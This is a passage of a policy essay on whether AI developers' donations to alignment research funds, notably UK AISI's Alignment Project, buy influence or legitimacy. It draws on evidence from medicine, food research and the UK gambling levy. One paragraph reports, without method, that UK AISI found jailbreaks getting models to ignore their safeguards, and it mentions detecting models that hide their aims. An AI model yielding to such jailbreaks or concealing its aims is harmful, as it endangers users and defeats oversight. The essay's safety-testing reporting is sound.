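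The open sessions are probably the most useful change, since they let people outside a project see it before anyone has won the money. Staff must now also state, when proposing a partnership, how often and in what way they have met potential donors. This change is weaker, because staff already had to state on the old form whether they had identified potential donors, and the alcohol trial's organisers left out their meetings. An institute's director must also sign to confirm that staff followed appropriate procedures in approaching partners "to the extent possible", which leaves a good deal of room for exceptions.

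The 2018 changes would have helped less in the football dispute, in which the reviewers chose freely and the donor objected to the result. NIH now considers whether a gift comes with restrictions and whether the donor expects something in return, but neither check stops a donor from withholding money it has only promised. NIH could require the full sum before its reviewers meet, as a condition of putting the donor's name on the programme, though some donors would refuse.

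## Whether company money buys influence or legitimacy

No public record shows that an AI developer's payment changed what the Alignment Project funded or published. This is only mildly reassuring, because the records that could show it, such as score sheets and any grant agreements the companies use, are private. Ministers have praised the companies, but it is unclear whether this has made anyone trust the companies more. Experiments involving a food company suggest that people trust research less when it has a corporate partner, and that safeguards restore only part of the lost trust.

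### Influence before an award

A company that helps choose a fund's research questions can shape the research without rejecting any applications. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* gives the example of the sugar industry, whose internal documents from 1959 to 1971 show how it drew attention away from eating less sugar by funding research into a tooth decay vaccine and enzymes that break up dental plaque. The scientists may have done that work honestly and well. An alignment fund would be doing the equivalent if it paid for many ways to make powerful models safer to sell, but never for research on when developers should hold a model back.

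Drafts of the Alignment Project's research priorities, with the funders' comments, would show whether company money influenced them. UK AISI has published only the final list, which its own staff wrote with some outside help. It did tell applicants that they could investigate new threats as well as defences, so a team could propose to look for faults and not just fix them. The AI Safety Fund is a clearer case, because the developers announced the money together with its focus on evaluating models. Even there, a donor with no stake in the developers might have chosen the same focus.

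*Conflicted and confused*, an article on British university research funded by industries that harm health, argues that officials who favour such partnerships assume companies and researchers have compatible interests, when those interests often diverge. The interests of AI developers and alignment researchers probably diverge less than those of cigarette makers and cancer researchers, since a model that ignores instructions is a bad product. Developers and alignment researchers diverge most where a finding would delay a release or justify a costly rule.

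Scoring is the next opportunity for influence. Each funder in the Alignment Project could score applications by its own criteria, though OpenAI says its grant did not affect the selection. The scores would be the best evidence of influence, but a single low score would prove little, because the company might have spotted a real flaw. If a developer scored ordinary proposals 0.2 points below the expert panel on a five-point scale, but proposals to test its own models 1.5 points below, self-interest would be the most likely explanation, unless the panel had missed serious weaknesses specifically in the proposals to test the developer's models. NSF avoided the problem in its fairness programme by not letting Amazon see any proposals.

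Funders can also apply pressure outside the scoring process, as the National Football League did when its advisers complained to NIH officials about a research team. That case became known through emails and witnesses, and no such emails about the Alignment Project are public.

### Influence after an award

Grant terms matter most when a project produces an unwelcome result. A funder might delay the paper, ask for changes or stop paying. The best evidence of such interference would be the agreement itself and any differences between the draft a team showed its funder and the paper it published. The UK government's agreement includes no right to approve papers, but it covers only the projects that the department funds. UK AISI told applicants that the terms were typically not negotiable, which makes it harder for a funder to win a special concession from one university, but also harder for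 a university to remove a bad clause.

Self-censorship by researchers is harder to detect, because the proposals it prevents are never written. An anonymous survey could ask people who considered applying whether they had changed or dropped an idea for fear of displeasing a funder. A study could also compare the proposals that the same researchers send to funds with and without company money. UK AISI has published neither kind of study about its 800 applicants.

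Some of this caution would exist without any fund. AI developers employ many alignment researchers, and a doctoral student who hopes to work for a developer has reason not to embarrass it, whoever pays for her research.

Company money can also drive people away from a field. In Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025), John McAlaney, who studies online gambling at Bournemouth University, said that good behavioural psychologists he knew "would never go near gambling research" because of the risk to their reputations. At the time, donations from gambling companies paid for much of that research. If something similar happened in alignment, the researchers most suspicious of developers would not apply for funding.

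### UK AISI as tester and fundraiser

A funding body that wants to keep its partners has its own reason not to offend them. This matters more for UK AISI than for most funders, because the institute also tests models made by companies that pay into its fund.

No UK law obliges a company to show UK AISI an unreleased model, so the institute relies on voluntary agreements for testing before release. The government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI in July 2025, nine days before the Alignment Project opened. Neither is legally binding, and both go beyond testing. The one with OpenAI, for example, covers possible investment in British computing infrastructure. A harsh report could therefore put access to models and possible investment at risk, as well as a research grant.

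UK AISI has still published unflattering results. In May 2024, it reported that all the models it had tested, which it identified by code names, were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. In November 2024, it and its US counterpart reported that testers could routinely get round the safeguards of a named model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In December 2025, five months after Anthropic joined the fund, UK AISI reported that it had found jailbreaks that worked for many kinds of harmful request in every system it had tested.

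These reports show that the contributions did not silence UK AISI, but the reports cannot rule out that it softened its wording, delayed a report or left out a company's name. An institute under pressure would be more likely to do these things than to suppress a finding. Google is a useful comparison because it also works with UK AISI but does not back the Alignment Project. If UK AISI reported on the contributors' models as quickly and bluntly as on Google's, the contributions probably made little difference.

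Company money probably puts less pressure on UK AISI than its need for access to unreleased models does. The government could easily replace OpenAI's grant with part of the new money it has pledged to UK AISI, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses. Moving the fund to another public body, such as UKRI, would separate fundraising from testing, but UK AISI would still depend on developers for access.

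### Evidence from drug trials and AI academics

Medicine has the best evidence on whether a study's funding is linked to its results. Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, published the review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. The review combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding.

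Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked. If 50 of every 100 independent studies were favourable, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored ones would be, with a plausible range of roughly 58 to 69. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. Only four papers covered harms, too few to show whether sponsorship mattered.

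Careless methods do not seem to explain the gap. Company-sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients at random and following them up, and better at hiding who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. If 90% of independent studies drew conclusions that matched their results, about 75% of company-sponsored studies would.

Cochrane attributes the difference to an industry bias that standard checks of study quality do not capture. A company might compare its drug with a weak alternative or choose outcomes that the drug is likely to improve. The moderate drinking trial shows how a design can favour a sponsor before anyone enrols. Part of the gap could also have an innocent cause, because companies pay for large trials mainly of products that already look promising. The review's searches ended in 2015, so it does not cover newer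 trials.

These figures apply only loosely to alignment research. In many of the trials, the sponsor owned the product and controlled the study, and a drug trial can produce a result that benefits the sponsor. A theorem about overseeing AI systems seldom makes one company look good or bad. The closest parallel is research that tests a developer's models, and the AI Safety Fund pays for such research. The fund's second round had only 11 projects, so even a bias as large as the one in medicine would produce about seven favourable results instead of five or six, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

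Research on company money in AI departments has so far shown mainly how common it is. *The Grey Hoodie Project* examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding it could trace had received money from large technology companies. This doesn't establish that the money changed their work, because companies give to successful professors, and a professor may already have held views that a company likes. A better test would compare how researchers' topics and findings changed after their first company grant with how those of similar colleagues who never took one changed over the same period.

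### How a corporate partner affects trust

Ministers and some of the companies presented the Alignment Project partly as a way to increase trust in AI. The UK government said in its February 2026 press release that progress on alignment would "boost confidence and trust in AI" and so support its adoption. OpenAI's statement in the release did not mention trust.

People may trust the research less, however, because companies help pay for it. Besley, McCright and colleagues tested this with hypothetical food research in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (2017). In their first experiment, 526 US adults read about a planned study of trans fats, which food manufacturers used to improve texture and shelf life. The study's partners were some combination of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and a campaigning group, the Union of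 Concerned Scientists. Participants rated how fair they expected the research to be on a scale from 1 to 7.

The university alone scored 5.17 for perceived fairness, and the university with Kellogg's scored 4.23. On average, including Kellogg's lowered the score by 0.92 points, while including the campaigning group raised it by 0.41. Including the university or the government agency made no clear difference. All four partners together, the combination most like the Alignment Project, scored 4.56, compared with 5.29 without Kellogg's. Only 26 and 35 people rated those two combinations, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

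The second experiment, with 627 people, was about the possible benefits of genetically modified grain, and including Kellogg's in the partnership again lowered the score. In a third, people described the partnership in their own words. Of those whose version included Kellogg's, 77 percent made a negative comment, compared with 28 percent of the others. But 30 percent of those who read about Kellogg's thought the other partners might keep it in check.

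Besley, Zahry and colleagues (2019), in *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*, then tested whether safeguards would help. Participants read about one or more of three safeguards: a rule that kept the partners from influencing the university's researchers, an independent advisory board, and a promise to publish all data and analyses.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in fairness score with Kellogg's | Effect of safeguards |
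|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, trans fats | 526 | −0.92 | Not tested |
| 2017, modified grain | 627 | −0.73 | Not tested |
| 2019, one safeguard | 1,263 | −0.96 to −1.27 | +0.17 to +0.42 |
| 2019, up to three safeguards | 1,076 | About −1 | One helped a little, and more added nothing |

In the first of the 2019 experiments, the arm's-length rule helped most. It raised the score by 0.42 points, which would make up about two fifths of the loss when Kellogg's joined the university. In the second, university partnerships with Kellogg's scored between 4.45 and 5.20, depending on the safeguards. The lowest score for a university working with the campaigning group was 5.51, so no combination of safeguards closed the gap. The two experiments gave different results on whether an advisory board helped, and *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence* warns against ranking the three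 measures.

The experiments may understate what good rules can do. Participants read a short description of an invented project, and a few lines about a rule are much less convincing than decades of evidence that it works, which the Health Effects Institute can offer. The samples came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and do not represent the US public. Attitudes to Kellogg's may also be a poor guide to attitudes to OpenAI. But Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, surveyed economists and a representative sample of Americans and also found that authors' conflicts of interest lowered trust in a paper.

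None of these studies measured what people thought of the company afterwards. A company could gain legitimacy while the research it funded lost some, especially if the company wanted to impress ministers rather than the public.

### Whether the exchange is worth it

Critics can argue that developers get a lot of credit for little money. The title of the February 2026 press release named OpenAI and Microsoft, although OpenAI's grant was about a fifth of the total. The funding also brought praise from a deputy prime minister, which an ordinary advertisement could not have done. *Advancing whose interests*, a criticism of Nestlé's partnership with a university in Africa, makes a similar argument about the food industry. It says companies end up "cloaking themselves in the legitimacy of academia and science" while they work against stricter rules.

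The more serious charge is that such credit helps to put off regulation. A minister can more easily explain why the UK has no law on advanced AI by pointing to a fund backed by the main developers. But the government had delayed a planned AI bill before the Alignment Project opened, so the fund cannot have caused that first delay. The February press release did not mention regulation. Stronger evidence for the charge would be a minister or official citing the companies' support as a reason not to legislate.

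Defenders of company funding can point to the dozen or so projects that OpenAI's grant could pay for. If one of them produces a reliable way to detect a model that hides its aims, the method will work just as well whoever paid for it. The money also goes to outside teams, which a company controls less than it does its own staff. Refusing the money would not make the developers less powerful, because they would still own the models that many researchers need to study.

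Both arguments depend on what would have happened without the companies. If the government would have paid for the same projects anyway, the companies gained credit without adding to the research. The lack of a second round in 2026 suggests that the government had no replacement money ready, which favours the defenders. But if the companies' support makes a useful law less likely, that harm could outweigh the benefit of even a dozen good projects.

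### The UK gambling levy

A compulsory levy would keep the companies' money in the fund but remove their choice about giving it. The UK made this change for gambling in April 2025. Previously, the regulator required gambling operators to contribute each year to one or more organisations working on gambling harm, and much of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that commissioned research, prevention and treatment. *UK Government's 2025 Statutory Levy on Gambling Operators*, an article by the law firm CMS, quotes the gambling minister, Baroness Twycross, as saying that relying on voluntary donations was "no longer fit for purpose".

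The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* describes the new system, in which operators pay a fixed percentage of their gross gambling yield, the money they keep after paying out winnings. The rate is 1.1 percent for most online operators, 0.5 percent for casinos and betting shops, and 0.1 or 0.2 percent for smaller sectors such as bingo. The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, collects the money under ministers' direction. Half goes to treatment, 30 percent to prevention and 20 percent to research, mostly through UKRI.

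The gambling levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, so the research share was nearly £24 million. UKRI expects to spend about £20 million to £25 million a year on the gambling programme until 2030, nearly as much each year as the Alignment Project awarded in its only round. Operators cannot withdraw their money if they dislike a finding, and researchers can plan beyond a single grant.

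#### Disputes over topics and past funding

The gambling levy did not end arguments about industry influence. In June 2025, UKRI invited bids for a £10 million research centre. Will Prochaska, who directs the Coalition to End Gambling Ads, told Times Higher Education that the research themes and the first policy on conflicts of interest "could have been written by the gambling industry". He objected that companies have always preferred studies of what is wrong with individual gamblers to studies of addictive products and advertising. The call for bids also required partnerships with organisations outside universities and gave industry as one example.

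UKRI revised the call seven times in less than two months. It said that applicants did not have to work with gambling companies, and could do so only where the research required it and for a limited time. It also promised to study both individual and structural causes of harm.

UKRI's later awards partly answer the criticism. By August 2026 they included 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence. Judging by their titles, at least three directly address the industry's conduct, covering limits on marketing, sponsorship in sport and the commercial causes of harm. Many of the others are about particular groups of gamblers or their treatment. That mix might reflect the field's old habits, but reviews of treatment also help the health services the levy pays for. UKRI now describes the new centre as "free from industry involvement", according to Focus Gaming News' *UK launches largest independent gambling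 harms research centre*.

Some academics wanted UKRI to wait at least three years before funding anyone who had taken money from GambleAware or similar bodies. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths, University of London, said that a five-year delay was good practice in such fields. McAlaney replied that this would rule out nearly every established gambling researcher in the country. UKRI chose instead to rely on peer review and its checks for conflicts of interest. Alignment research could face the same choice if companies paid for most of it for a decade and a government then tried to fund it independently.

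The change also had drawbacks. GambleAware (2025) announced that its work would pass to public bodies by April 2026. SBC News (2026) reported that Gamban, which makes software that blocks gambling websites, had closed a joint programme that offered users free blocking tools and confidential support. Gamban blamed a decision by the public body responsible for prevention in England not to fund limited companies. Under a similar rule, an alignment levy could not fund start-ups, which the Alignment Project invited to apply.

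#### What a levy on AI developers would need

A levy on developers' UK sales could be set at a low rate. If those sales came to £4 billion a year (an invented figure), a levy of 0.5 percent would raise £20 million a year, about three quarters of the Alignment Project's total. OpenAI and Anthropic would pay in proportion to their sales, as would developers that now contribute nothing. Because the payments would be compulsory, ministers would have no donations to thank the companies for.

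Identifying who should pay would be harder for AI than for gambling. Gambling operators need a licence, so the regulator already has a list of them and their income, but AI developers need no equivalent licence. The government would have to decide whether to charge only companies that train advanced models or also those that sell products built on them. It would also have to decide how to count the UK sales of a foreign company that includes AI in a larger subscription.

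Research funding from a levy would also grow and shrink with the industry. If research on gambling harm leads people to gamble less, the gambling levy will raise less. An alignment levy would have the same weakness if the research it funded persuaded governments to restrict AI sales. Gambling operators can still lobby for a lower rate, and they will have an opportunity at the levy's first formal review, which CMS expects by 2030.

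A levy would not give researchers access to the models either. Gambling researchers can learn a lot from surveys, bank records and advertisements, but some alignment research depends on access that only the developer can give. If the levy made developers less willing to share their models voluntarily, that research could become harder to do even with more funding. To prevent that, Parliament would have to give UK AISI, or researchers it approved, a legal right of access.
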